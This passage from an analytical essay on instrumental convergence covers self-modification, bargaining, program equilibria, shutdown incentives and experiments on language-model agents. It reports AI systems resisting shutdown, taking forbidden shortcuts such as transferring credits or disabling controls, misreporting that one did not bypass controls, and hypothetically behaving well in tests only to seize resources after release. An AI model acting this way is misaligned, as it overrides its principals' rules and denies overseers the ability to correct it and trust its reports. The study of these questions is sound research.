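Southan, Ward and Semler anticipated this and call it the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of something it will need. They make an exception for the goal itself, because an agent that gives up a goal will never fail at it while still having it. Southan added in the discussion that preserving a goal is usually useful and often rational. They claim only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, and do not predict what agents will do.

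The critic has the better argument if the agent maximises expected utility, because the calculation uses the utility function the agent has when it chooses. If Marian's utility is 1 for a blue wall and 0 for any other, pressing the button has an expected utility of 1 and not pressing has 0. Her utility function has no exception for walls that stay unpainted after she has lost interest. Adding one would give her a different goal, such as never failing at anything she currently wants, which she could achieve perfectly by wanting nothing.

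Several commenters thought that Southan, Ward and Semler must have short-sighted agents in mind. One of them imagined an agent that can make ten paperclips in either of two ways, one of which also replaces its interest in paperclips with an interest in cakes. Suppose that on the next day it will make ten more paperclips if it still wants them, or 30 cakes if it has changed. What it does depends on what it adds up:

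| What the agent counts | Total if it keeps its goal | Total if it changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today's paperclips only | 10 | 10 |
| Paperclips on both days | 20 | 10 |
| On each day, whatever it wants on that day | 20 | 40 |

The agent in the top row is indifferent, and the one in the middle keeps its goal. The bottom agent changes its goal, and would rather switch to one it could satisfy without effort. Another commenter pointed to a 2016 paper by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, who similarly conclude that agents that judge the future by their current goals resist changes to those goals, while agents they call hedonistic modify themselves. Southan answered that the timing problem isn't about hedonistic agents and doesn't depend on whether an agent is short-sighted.

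Even an agent that judges the future by its current goals will protect them only where losing them would affect its choices. A commenter gave the example of an agent that wants to make paperclips without killing anyone, and plans to collect materials and then make the paperclips. If killing people at the second step would not produce more paperclips, the agent can drop its goal of not killing anyone while it collects the materials, without making the outcome worse by its current standards. An agent that foresaw a longer future would have more reason to keep that goal, because it might matter later.

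Southan describes the paper's target as narrow because an AI system might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality. For instance, its designers might have given it the kind of commitment that people have to their deepest values. That seems right, and expected utility maximisation is one such commitment, since it judges every future by present goals. The paper therefore shows that goal preservation needs this stronger assumption and doesn't follow merely from having an end and taking the means to it. The formal results on resources rest on the same assumption, so anyone who accepts those results can't object to it here.

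### Rewriting the decision rule

A causal decision theorist might want to change how it decides, as well as its abilities or goals. The cases so far haven't involved a predictor, but Pay for Ignorance does. The predictor gives an agent 100 paperclips in advance if it expects the agent to hand over one later. A causal decision theorist wouldn't hand one over, so it ends up with nothing. We can leave out the option to pay for ignorance, so that the agent always learns the prediction before it decides.

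Suppose the causalist can rewrite its program so that it will hand over the paperclip, and the rewrite itself uses no resources. Whether the causalist wants to make this change depends on when the predictor examines the program.

If the predictor hasn't made its prediction yet, rewriting the program will cause it to predict that the agent will pay. The agent will then receive 100 paperclips and give up one, leaving 99. Without the rewrite it would get nothing, so it would give up almost 99 paperclips to become an agent that pays.

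If the predictor has already examined the program, rewriting it can't affect the award. Let q be the probability the causalist gives to having received the 100 paperclips. Its expected total is 100q if it leaves itself alone and 100q − 1 if it rewrites itself, so it expects to lose a paperclip by rewriting itself, whatever q is.

An agent that doesn't know the timing can weigh these two cases. If p is the probability that the examination is still to come, the rewrite has an expected gain of

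99p − (1 − p) = 100p − 1

With these stakes, the causalist therefore rewrites itself if p, the chance of a future predictor, is more than 1%.

Evidential and functional decision theorists give different answers:

| Theory the agent starts with | Gain from a rewrite before the examination | Gain from a rewrite after it, but before learning the prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 99 | −1 |
| Evidential, with sophisticated choice | 99 | 99 |
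| Functional | 0 | 0 |

The evidential decision theorist judges that it gains from rewriting itself in both cases, because deciding to do so is evidence that the predictor expected it to pay. The functional decision theorist gains nothing from rewriting itself, because it would have paid anyway.

However, the causalist doesn't turn itself into a functional decision theorist. Its new rule treats predictions differently depending on whether they were made before or after the rewrite. Suppose one predictor examined it yesterday, another will examine it tomorrow, and each makes the same offer. It will rewrite itself to pay the second and refuse the first. If both predictors are accurate, it ends up with 99 paperclips, whereas it would have ended up with none without the rewrite. A functional decision theorist pays both and ends up with 198. The causalist doesn't consider its choice a mistake,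 because by the time it could rewrite itself, it could no longer affect the first award.

The search for steel gives the agent no such reason to rewrite itself. As long as its goals stay the same and it learns normally, it will want to follow its best plan, so forcing itself to do so through a rewrite would add nothing. Agents with other flaws, such as the one that kept putting off its search because it discounted tomorrow so heavily, may still want to rewrite themselves. For an agent without such flaws, the new reason to do so comes from the predictor.

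This reason also depends on what predictors reward. If a predictor gave 100 paperclips to agents it expected to keep the single paperclip, a causalist would have no reason to change its decision rule. So we can't conclude that all agents would converge on the same decision theory by rewriting themselves. They would adapt to the predictors they expected to meet, and an agent that expected to meet none could keep its current rule.

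### Trusting the result

An agent that changes itself in any way has to judge whether the resulting agent will act well by its present standards. It has to trust the successor's reasoning in general rather than work out every later choice in advance, because a successor whose every choice it could foresee would hardly be worth building.

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical obstacle to such trust. Suppose an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe, using a formal system T that includes ordinary arithmetic. The agent is considering a successor that would use the same rule and the same system.

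1. The successor will take an act only if T proves that the act is safe.
2. To approve the successor on general grounds, the agent must prove in T that whenever T proves an act safe, the act is safe.
3. By Löb's theorem, if T proves "if T proves X, then X is true", then T proves X itself.
4. So if the agent could give the proof it needs, T would prove every act safe, including acts that are obviously dangerous.

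An agent with a reliable system therefore can't approve a successor with an equally strong system on these grounds. It can approve a successor with a weaker system if T proves that system reliable. But that successor faces the same problem with its own successor, so each generation would have to reason with a weaker system than the last. The problem arises even without a successor if the agent has to approve its own future reasoning in the same way.

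This obstacle affects agents that insist on proof. An expected utility maximiser doesn't need proof and can accept some risk that its successor will go wrong. Suppose each rewrite lets a paperclip maker produce 5% more, but has a 1% chance of corrupting its goals so that it makes none. Each rewrite multiplies its expected output by 1.05 × 0.99, or about 1.04. If it maximises expected paperclips, it will keep rewriting itself. After 100 rewrites, its expected output is about 48 times its starting level, although there is a 63% chance that it no longer makes paperclips.

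An easily satisfied agent would stop much sooner. The one that needed to reach a threshold of 3 already had a 97.2% chance of success. It would never agree to three such rewrites in a row, because together they carry almost a 3% risk of failure, which is more than the 2.8% risk it already faced.

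## What changes when other agents can predict and respond?

The predictors in the examples so far only paid out according to a fixed rule. Other agents have their own goals, and they can change their plans in response to what an agent can do or seems likely to do. An extra option does no harm to a lone planner, because the planner can always leave it unused, but it can do harm when other agents respond to its existence.

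### An option worth removing

Suppose an agent that makes paperclips wants to buy steel from a mine owner. The steel would let the agent make 50 more paperclips, and the owner would sell it for anything above 10 paperclips. The owner names a single price and refuses to haggle. If the owner knows that the agent can pay up to 45 paperclips, the price will be 45, since the agent would rather pay that than go without.

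| The agent's money | Price | Agent's final total | Owner's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15, all of it available | 15 | 50 | 5 |
| 45, all of it available | 45 | 50 | 35 |
| 45, with 30 locked away | 15 | 80 | 5 |

The richer agent in the second row ends up no better off than the poorer one, because the owner takes the whole difference. The agent would have been wrong to give up anything to get the extra 30. In the third row, the agent has put 30 into a fund that it can't spend on steel. This removes its option of paying more than 15, and it finishes with 30 more than it would have otherwise.

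In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls an idea he had as a graduate student, that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". If a bargainer is free to give way, the other side may count on it.

The example holds whichever side is right about Newcomb's problem, because locking up the money causes the price to fall, so a causal decision theorist would do it too.

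It also doesn't refute Tarsney's result that agents prefer a position that offers all the same lotteries and some more. The agent with 45 to spend lacks one option that the locked agent has, buying steel for 15, because the owner won't offer it that price. To apply the result, we first have to work out how everyone else would react to each position, as well as what the agent could physically do.

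The owner also has to be able to see the lock. Suppose the owner can't, and thinks the agent is equally likely to have 45 or 15 available. Asking for 45 gives the owner an expected gain of 17.5, and asking for 15 gives 5. So the owner asks for 45, and an agent that can pay only 15 gets no steel, though both sides would have gained from a sale at 15. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, an online essay, makes the general point that a strategy can be the best one given an agent's uncertainty and still lead to a conflict that leaves everyone worse off. Even very intelligent agents may therefore fail to avoid such conflicts.

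Other agents may respond to what an agent seems likely to do as well as to what it can do. In the original steel example, searching was worth 128 paperclips and immediate production was worth 100. Suppose the neighbours might see the search as a threat and wreck the factory, leaving the agent with no paperclips. The agent should then search only if the chance of this is below about 22%. An agent with nearly absolute power could ignore such reactions, which is one reason the results for a lone planner fit that kind of agent best.

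### When gaining power means taking it

An agent can gain power without anyone else losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together, each so meek that they would accept whatever toppings anyone else suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, in his sense, because each could get any toppings by suggesting them.

He thinks power becomes at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and aren't willing to defer to each other. One agent can then get the outcome it wants only if the others can't prevent it. He leaves open exactly when disempowering others is a convergent instrumental goal.

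Agents don't necessarily compete for physical resources, even though these look more rivalrous than power because two agents can't use the same tonne of steel. If both want only the total number of paperclips to be high, neither cares who holds the steel, provided that both would use it equally well. Agents with different goals can both gain by trading, as the paperclip maker and the mine owner did. Seeking resources leads an agent to take them from others when the others want them for something else and taking is easier than buying or finding more.

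*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) offers two conjectures about when powerful agents would disempower others. The first is that an agent whose objective is certain, open-ended and always increasing will do so in all or almost all cases. The second is that an agent whose objective is uncertain won't, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The reasoning is that other agents are likely to work against any very specific objective, so it may be rational to remove their ability to act.

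This gives an agent a motive to remove others, but the claim about "almost all cases" would also require that removing them usually takes fewer resources than making deals with them. An agent's uncertainty about its objective doesn't protect others by itself. An agent that is unsure whether it should make paperclips or staples can average the two objectives into a single utility function, which may still favour seizing all the steel. Uncertainty would help more if the agent expected to learn the right objective from the people it might otherwise disempower.

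### Experiments with two agents

Jacob Stavrianos described an existing intuition that most sufficiently advanced agents will fight over resources, and said it wasn't clear how to formalise this. Harris and Suo (2022) tried to measure something similar in *Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* and its sequel, *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions*.

In one experiment, a "human" agent and an "AI" agent move on a three-by-three grid. Each of the 81 combinations of positions has a random reward for each agent. The human agent first learns the best policy for its rewards while the AI agent moves at random. The human agent's policy is then fixed, and the AI agent learns the best response to it. This order represents an AI that learns so much faster than people that their behavior seems fixed while it learns.

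Harris and Suo then calculate each agent's power at each combination of positions, using an adapted version of Turner and colleagues' measure, average achievable reward. The correlation between the two agents' power is positive if both tend to have high power at the same combinations, and negative if one tends to have high power where the other has low power.

| Correlation between the agents' rewards | Correlation between their power |
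| --- | --- |
| 1 (identical goals) | 1 |
| About 0.2 | 0 |
| 0 (unrelated goals) | About −0.5 |

If the two agents have unrelated goals, the human agent has the least power when the AI agent is in the centre, where the AI agent has the most moves. The human agent benefits from the AI agent's freedom to move if their goals are identical. It then does slightly better with the AI agent in the centre and the human agent in a corner (0.921) than with their positions swapped (0.914).

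When Harris and Suo stopped the agents from occupying the same cell in the sequel's 31-cell maze, short-sighted agents became less opposed, because both did badly when they were adjacent. Far-sighted agents became more opposed. The AI agent could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor, and its power was highest in exactly the positions that let it do this. Its rewards were unrelated to the human agent's, so it gained from the trap without having harm as a goal.

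These results show that unrelated final goals can produce opposed instrumental ones, but the set-up makes conflict more likely. The human agent never adapts to an AI agent that has learned to exploit it, and neither agent can offer the other a deal. Each agent's rewards also depend on where the other is, so even a harmless move changes what the other can get. Harris and Suo say their conclusions are based on anecdotal examples, not a systematic study.

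The agents in these experiments also know everything relevant about their surroundings. A reader asked what would happen if two agents wanted the same house built but couldn't read each other's minds. Each might protect itself and gather resources to make sure the house turned out right, and they might end up fighting despite having the same goal. Harris replied that the model offers little insight into this case.

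### Programs that read each other

Suppose two agents share a deposit of steel, and each can either hold back or grab. If both hold back, each gets 2 tonnes. If both grab, each gets 1, because they waste steel in the struggle. If only one grabs, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each agent gets more by grabbing, whatever the other does, but both get more if both hold back than if both grab. Agents that could predict each other might do better than 1 tonne each.

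A causal decision theorist grabs. A functional decision theorist facing an exact copy of itself holds back, because both will make the same choice and 2 tonnes is better than 1. An evidential decision theorist also holds back, because its own choice is strong evidence of what its copy will choose. By holding back, these agents can end up with more than causal decision theorists would.

Exact copies are a special case. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that can read each other's code before they choose. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. This rule is very fragile, because a program that follows it would defect against a copy with one extra comment in its code, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation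 of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

A program could instead run the other program and copy its choice, but if both do this, neither ever finishes. Each program can avoid this by holding back a small fraction of the time without running the other, so that the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer) generalises this method and shows that it lets programs reach a much wider range of stable outcomes. Without a shared source of random numbers, however, they can't reach every outcome available to programs that read each other's code.

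LaVictoire and colleagues' FairBot looks for a proof. It holds back if it can prove that the other program will hold back against it, and otherwise it grabs. Two FairBots might seem equally likely to end up grabbing, each waiting for the other. In fact they always hold back:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs hold back.
2. If there is a proof of X, each FairBot will find a proof that the other holds back, so both will hold back and X will be true.
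3. Anyone who can read the two programs can prove step 2.
4. By Löb's theorem, a proof of step 2 is enough to prove X, so both programs hold back.

This theorem also stopped an agent from trusting its successor's proofs, but here it helps the two FairBots cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. The result also holds for programs that can search only proofs up to some length, if the limit is high enough.

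FairBot has what LaVictoire and colleagues consider a defect, which is that it holds back even against a program that always holds back. Their PrudentBot adds a second test: it holds back only if it can also prove that the other program would grab against one that always grabs. The tonnes that each program gets are:

| Other program | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
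| A FairBot written by someone else | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always holds back | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Always grabs | 1 | 1 | 1 |

PrudentBot takes everything from a program that would hold back whatever PrudentBot did. LaVictoire and colleagues defend this with the example of a cold. The virus could mutate and put its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't, so it resembles a player that always cooperates. People with colds don't feel obliged to cooperate in return by infecting their friends. Similarly, an agent like PrudentBot shows restraint only towards agents whose restraint depends on PrudentBot's.

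LaVictoire and colleagues compare the situation to Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would choose to run PrudentBot only if the other side hadn't read its program yet. Timing mattered in the same way when such an agent considered rewriting itself.

### Changing one's goals to keep a contract

Agents usually have reason to keep their final goals, but Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) note in *AGI Safety Literature Review* that an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because other agents would then be more willing to deal with it.

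Suppose the mine owner offers the paperclip maker steel on credit. With the steel it can make 150 paperclips instead of 100, but it will owe the owner 20 of them. If the agent wants only paperclips and decides again when the bill arrives, it won't pay. An owner who can read its program knows this and refuses to deliver, so the agent makes 100. If the agent first gives itself a desire to honour contracts that outweighs 20 paperclips, the owner delivers and the agent finishes with 130, so its original goal leads it to change its goals.

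The change is small, and a functional decision theorist wouldn't need it. But either agent would do best by only pretending to be honest, because an agent that fooled the owner would keep all 150. The contract therefore works only if the owner can tell a real commitment from a fake one.

### Would such agents leave anything to humans?

Some people have hoped that this kind of reasoning would protect humanity from a powerful AI that doesn't share human goals. People decide whether to build and release the AI, and they would rather not if it were going to take everything. If the AI is a functional decision theorist, it might treat their decision like the prediction in Newcomb's problem and leave them a share of the world's resources, even without an agreement.

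An online essay from 2022 argues that this is a misunderstanding. Functional decision theorists don't take one box out of a liking for cooperation, and they take both if the opaque box was filled without regard to what they would do. Similarly, an AI that wants paperclips will repay people for releasing it only if their decision depended on whether it would repay them. It won't repay people who would have released it anyway, because they are like the program that always holds back.

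We can make this condition exact. Suppose people release the AI with probability h if it would later share, and with probability d if it would later keep everything. It gets nothing if they don't release it, and it values resources in proportion to their amount. Leaving people a share s is then better for the AI only if

h × (1 − s) > d, which means s < 1 − d/h

| Chance of release if it would share | Chance of release if it would keep everything | The AI gains by sharing only if the share is below |
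| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 0% | 100% |
| 90% | 45% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% |

So people need to be able to tell what this particular AI would do long after its release. The essayist thinks they couldn't, because an AI that planned to betray them would make the same promises as an honest one and could hide the relevant parts of its reasoning in a system too complicated for people to understand. People might be more likely to release a friendly AI than a hostile one, but that doesn't solve the problem, because the hostile AI's choice depends only on how they would have treated different versions of itself.

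People also need bargaining power. The formula gives the most the AI would be willing to leave them, and as the sale of steel showed, the side that can't bind itself may get much less. If another developer is about to release a similar AI, that AI could offer a smaller share. The formula also assumes that people control the release, but the essayist expects a superintelligent AI to manipulate them or break out. People who understood an AI well enough to verify its side of the bargain could probably build one that helped them without a bargain.

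People might instead threaten the AI by committing to punish it in any future where they survived and it had refused to share. The essayist answers that an agent using functional decision theory would refuse to give in, because agents known to give in attract more threats. This refusal is itself a commitment of the kind Schelling described. Whether it helps the AI depends on which agents the AI expects to meet, since refusing gains it nothing against those that would carry out their threats regardless.

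One commenter accepted most of these arguments for half the universe, but not for a tiny share, between a millionth and a trillionth. By the formula, even a very slight dependence would make such a share worthwhile. The essayist had already guessed that a superintelligence that studied how people made their decision could become confident enough that the decision wasn't sensitive even to one part in 10²⁴, which is about a single star system's share of the resources within reach. This is a much stronger claim than the case against a large share requires. The commenter added that an AI willing to leave people a tiny share might still kill huge numbers of them in a conflict.

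Other commenters suggested a trade that doesn't depend on anyone inspecting the AI before its release. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, the world constantly splits into branches. In some branches, people may build an AI that shares their goals. They could then use some of their resources to make paperclips, on the condition that paperclip-making AIs in other branches spare the people there.

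The essayist saw little to gain from this, because people would be giving up resources in one branch to get them in another. That is right if they value resources in proportion to their amount, but one commenter said that a tiny fraction of the universe would come close to satisfying their own preferences. Suppose people succeed in 1% of branches and a paperclip maker takes over in the other 99%. Suppose also that a thousandth of a branch's resources would give people 90% of everything they could want there. If people give up 10% of the resources in their branches, and the paperclip maker gives up a thousandth in each of its own, it comes out slightly ahead:

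0.01 × 10% = 0.1% gained, against 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.099% lost

People go from getting what they want in 1% of branches to getting most of it in all of them.

The trade depends on difficult predictions, however. The paperclip maker must be able to work out that people in other branches would make paperclips only if it spared people in its own. People must also know which goals to serve. The essayist points out that different branches might contain AIs that want paperclips, gold obelisks or other things. With these numbers, dividing resources among many goals wouldn't increase the total people had to give up, as long as they guessed the goals and their frequencies correctly. But if less than about a tenth of those resources went to goals that such AIs actually had, people couldn't offer enough even by giving up everything. And a paperclip maker that followed causal decision theory would still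 keep its thousandth, because nothing it did could cause anyone in another branch to make a paperclip.

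## Do the assumptions hold for AI systems that are trained?

Developers train an AI system by rewarding some behaviour and adjusting the system until it behaves that way more often. If the system ends up with goals, they depend on what the developers rewarded and on how the system extends what it learned to new situations. The formal results assume that goals are drawn at random from a normal distribution, so we need a different assumption about goals to apply them to a trained system.

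### Goals that fit the training

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define the training-compatible goal set as every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was the best possible. They assume that the agent learns a goal from this set and that each goal is equally likely.

One example is CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was at the end of every training level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit that training. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

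Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They assume that:

1. no reward is negative;
2. the agent can't get from the new state back to any state it saw in training;
3. it can reach at least one state that it can keep returning to, and its discount factor is high enough for those visits to count as more than one visit in total.

If n states meet the third condition, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. The proof swaps rewards, as Turner and Tadepalli's does. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent could stay in some state forever, which is worth ten times the reward for one visit. It gets the reward for shutdown only once, so it shuts down only if that reward is more than ten times the other state's. If we swap the two rewards, it stays. Neither state occurred in training, so the swapped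 goal fits the training as well as the original did. With nine such states, at least 90% of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

The first assumption matters more than it seems to. In Turner and colleagues' model, the shutdown state keeps paying its reward forever, so adding the same amount to every reward changes nothing. Here shutdown ends the rewards, and adding or subtracting a constant can reverse the result. With independent, uniformly distributed rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, these are the chances that the agent avoids shutdown:

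| Range of rewards | One state it could stay in | Nine such states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 to 1 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| −1 to 1 | 50% | 99.8% |
| −2 to −1 | 0% | 0% |

The agent in the last row loses something at every step, like an agent whose designers penalise it for taking too long. It loses at most 2 if it shuts down and at least 10 if it carries on.

The agent's training behaviour must also still be optimal after the swap. Some swapped goals don't meet this condition if the agent could have reached the new states during training but never did, because it probably doesn't value them much. Some also don't meet it if the agent learned to accept shutdown in training and its goal treats the new shutdown like the old ones.

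Tarsney warns that results which depend on substantial assumptions about goals or the environment give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals. Krakovna and Kramar list their simplifying assumptions for others to relax, including the assumption that the agent learns a goal at all. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) similarly points out that Krakovna and Kramar's result is analytic, not experimental, and that it replaces an idealisation about optimal agents with one about training-compatible goals.

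Clark's own argument doesn't assume a distribution over goals. If an agent has to keep running for a while to achieve its goal, the chance that people will override it lowers the amount it can expect to achieve, so it has some reason to make an override less likely. This applies only if the agent regards its goal as settled and doesn't expect an override to correct any of its mistakes. Clark also concedes that the argument gives the direction of the effect but not its size, so it identifies an incentive without predicting what the agent will do. An agent may not act on an incentive, just as the paperclip maker didn't always look for steel when it had a reason to.

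### What training might leave behind

Thorstad sets out two reasons people usually give for expecting training to produce dangerous goals, and then replies to them. The first is reward misspecification, where developers reward something that isn't quite what they want. One agent was rewarded for seeing few unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The AI researcher Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligent system, told to cure cancer as fast as possible, that gives everyone tumours to run more trials.

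The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which the reward is correct but the agent learns a goal that matches the reward only in training, as in CoinRun. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Developers may also fail to notice a bad goal, because large systems are hard to interpret and a system with one may have reason to hide it.

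Thorstad accepts that training will produce some misaligned goals, but not all of them are dangerous. A system that cares slightly too much about whether people drink green tea is misaligned but harmless. A system would cause a catastrophe only if it gave far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or valued something else so much that this harm hardly counted. He thinks training makes such extreme errors less likely as systems become more capable and meet a wider range of situations. Developers also don't have to write a language model's goals as a formula. When he told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would infect everyone with tumours, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

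The GPT-4o example shows that the model understands why the plan is wrong. That rules out one cause of disaster, a system taking an instruction too literally because it doesn't know better. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do if a harmful act were available and useful, since an agent can know what people value without being motivated by it.

Much depends on whether training can detect the goals it needs to remove. Suppose nine in ten of the goals a system might learn would lead it to resist shutdown, and each round of training eliminates half of the remaining goals of this kind. After ten rounds, fewer than 1% of the goals left would lead to resistance. But if a system with such a goal behaves well whenever it expects bad behavior to be penalized, training eliminates none of these goals, and the share stays at nine in ten.

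*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) predicts the second outcome for very capable systems. A misaligned system would behave well in training because it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else. This would earn it high rewards, which would reinforce the goals that had motivated the behaviour. The system would need to have such a goal already, and to care enough about what happens after training to give up what it could gain now, which an agent with a low discount factor wouldn't do.

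In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that staying switched on might help an agent with several goals finish a report but conflict with its goal of respecting what people want. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat the disgusting thing it has found but drops it when asked.

The same point limits a theorem of Thornley's that Thorstad discusses. Under its conditions, an agent that expects a better result if nobody presses its shutdown button will try to stop people from pressing it. One condition is that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button. Training could make the agent object to tampering, though developers would still need to check that it also objected in new situations.

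### Shortcuts in office tasks

In most experiments on language models, researchers assign a task and observe whether the model uses unwelcome means that help it complete the task. These experiments mostly don't test which goals training produces.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven tasks of the kind a remote office assistant might do, using files and command-line tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team was short of credits and the model had to keep the team's cloud services from being throttled. It could scale services down and request an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In other tasks, the shortcut was to use an account with a higher computing quota, or to disable the controls that were about to shut down a machine the model was working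 on.

They ran every task in eight versions, three times per model, which made 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The rates in six of the versions, with 210 runs each, were:

| Version | Runs with the shortcut |
| --- | --- |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the task is described as critical | 1.9% |
| The same, but the rules are vague | 6.7% |
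| Shortcut permitted and useful | 8.1% |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 0.5% |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 17.6% |

The two versions that permit the shortcut come closest to testing instrumental reasoning. They differ in whether the shortcut helps with the task, and the models almost never took it when it didn't help. Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect, but even then more than four-fifths of the runs didn't include the shortcut, and most ended with the task unfinished.

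If the models weighed the task against the rules by expected utility, we would expect them to break the rules more often for a more valuable task. Calling the task critical made no difference. But the word may not have changed how much the models valued success, and with four cases in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

The rate also varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro took the shortcut in about 17% of their runs and accounted for two-thirds of all cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. In one run of the credits task with the official procedure blocked, GPT-5.5 reported that the team was still 500 credits short and left the task incomplete. In the same situation, GLM-5.1 transferred the credits and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. If convergence depended only on the task and the ability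 to plan, two models that both understood the situation should have acted alike, but these two evidently gave the rules different weight.

The instructions also affected how often the models took the shortcut. In a follow-up on three tasks, the two Gemini models took it in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them to report problems instead of breaking the rules cut this to 4 of 18, as did giving them an approved way to record that the task couldn't be completed.

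Models might also behave differently if they suspect they are being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found only 11 runs in which a model clearly said it might be in a test, but a model can suspect this without saying so. They do not claim that their results confirm instrumental convergence, and they found no sign of models planning strategically against their users.

In experiments on shutdown, results have depended on how the instructions were worded. Thorstad discusses one experiment in which some leading models usually continued past a shutdown notice to finish a set of maths problems. A team at Google DeepMind then found that clearer instructions eliminated this behaviour in the three models it tested. A model that avoids shutdown to finish its task, but accepts it once told that shutdown takes priority, could be choosing suitable means of carrying out its instructions in both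 cases. Its behaviour gives us little reason to think that it has any other aim that would lead it to avoid shutdown.

The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 were also working on an assigned task, a cybersecurity evaluation. So the investigation published in August by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, is evidence about how agents behave when given a task, not about what they would do with randomly drawn goals.

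### A key without a door

A model might gather something because it is useful, or because the model tends to gather things of that kind. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small experiment that distinguishes these two reasons. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, to move through a grid to a goal square. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model needed a key. In another, they removed the door but left the key. The third set had two equally short paths, with a useless key on one of them.

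| Grid | Runs in which the model picked up the key |
| --- | --- |
| Locked door | 100% |
| No door | 17% |
| No door, key on one of two equally short paths | 67% |

The first two rows show that the model mostly treats the key as a means of reaching the goal. But GPT-OSS-20B took the path with the key two-thirds of the time, though an agent that wanted only to reach the goal square would have no reason to prefer that path. It also reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71% versus 76%). In the grids with no door, three-quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key.

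Thorstad argued that a system trained on text from nearly all areas of human knowledge was unlikely to collect keys and ignore chests. These results partly support him, because the model still reached its goal in 99% of the runs with a useless key and no door. They also show that a language model can be drawn to a useless object, perhaps because keys are so often useful in its training text. A researcher who tested only grids with a locked door would have attributed every key pickup to planning.

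The experiment tested only one model, one kind of resource and one kind of goal, so it can't show whether different goals lead to the same means. But it illustrates why experiments on resource gathering need a version in which the resource is useless.

### Predictors made from copies

None of these tasks rewards a model according to a forecast of its choice, so we can't tell from the results whether it would take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Asking the model might not settle this, because it has probably learned from many discussions of the problem and could repeat an answer that doesn't guide its choices. Models' reports also don't always match their actions. In one case that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues describe, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed the controls that were about to end a training run and then reported that it had avoided bypassing them.

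Researchers could compare a model's answers with its actual choices by putting something useful for its task in the boxes, such as computing credits. They could also build a real predictor by first running a copy of the model on the same problem and filling the opaque box only if the copy takes one box. If the model's output isn't random, this predictor is always right.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, which complicates the test. If a model takes one box in 80% of runs, its choice matches the copy's 68% of the time, which looks accurate enough for an evidentialist to take one box. But if the model's information already includes its 80% rate, its choice on this occasion gives no further evidence about the copy, and an evidentialist would take both boxes. So an evidentialist model could take one box or two, depending on its beliefs about itself.

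Ordinary safety testing can have a similar structure, because developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour after release. Suppose a system values release at 100 and could gain another 10 by seizing resources afterwards, but developers won't release it if it seizes them in the test. If it can tell the test from real use, it can behave well in the test and seize resources after release, whatever its decision theory.

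If a system can't tell the test from deployment, it holds back if it follows functional decision theory, because a decision procedure that seized resources in deployment would also have seized them in the test. A system that follows causal decision theory also holds back if it thinks there is more than about a 9% chance that this is the test, because seizing resources would lose it 100 in the test and gain it only 10 in deployment. The two theories lead to different actions only when the system is fairly confident that the test is over.

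### Varying the goals and the time available

To test for convergence, researchers would have to assign many different goals and vary whether resources help with them. They would also need to vary how long the agent has to use what it gathers. Suppose an agent makes one paperclip per step, or can spend five steps gathering steel and then make two per step:

| Steps available | Paperclips if it starts at once | Paperclips if it gathers steel first |
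| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 30 |

An agent that plans how to make paperclips gathers steel when it has 20 steps but not when it has 8, and never gathers steel it can't use. An agent that likes collecting steel might gather it every time. Renaming the resource would help show whether the agent was responding to the resource's use or its name.

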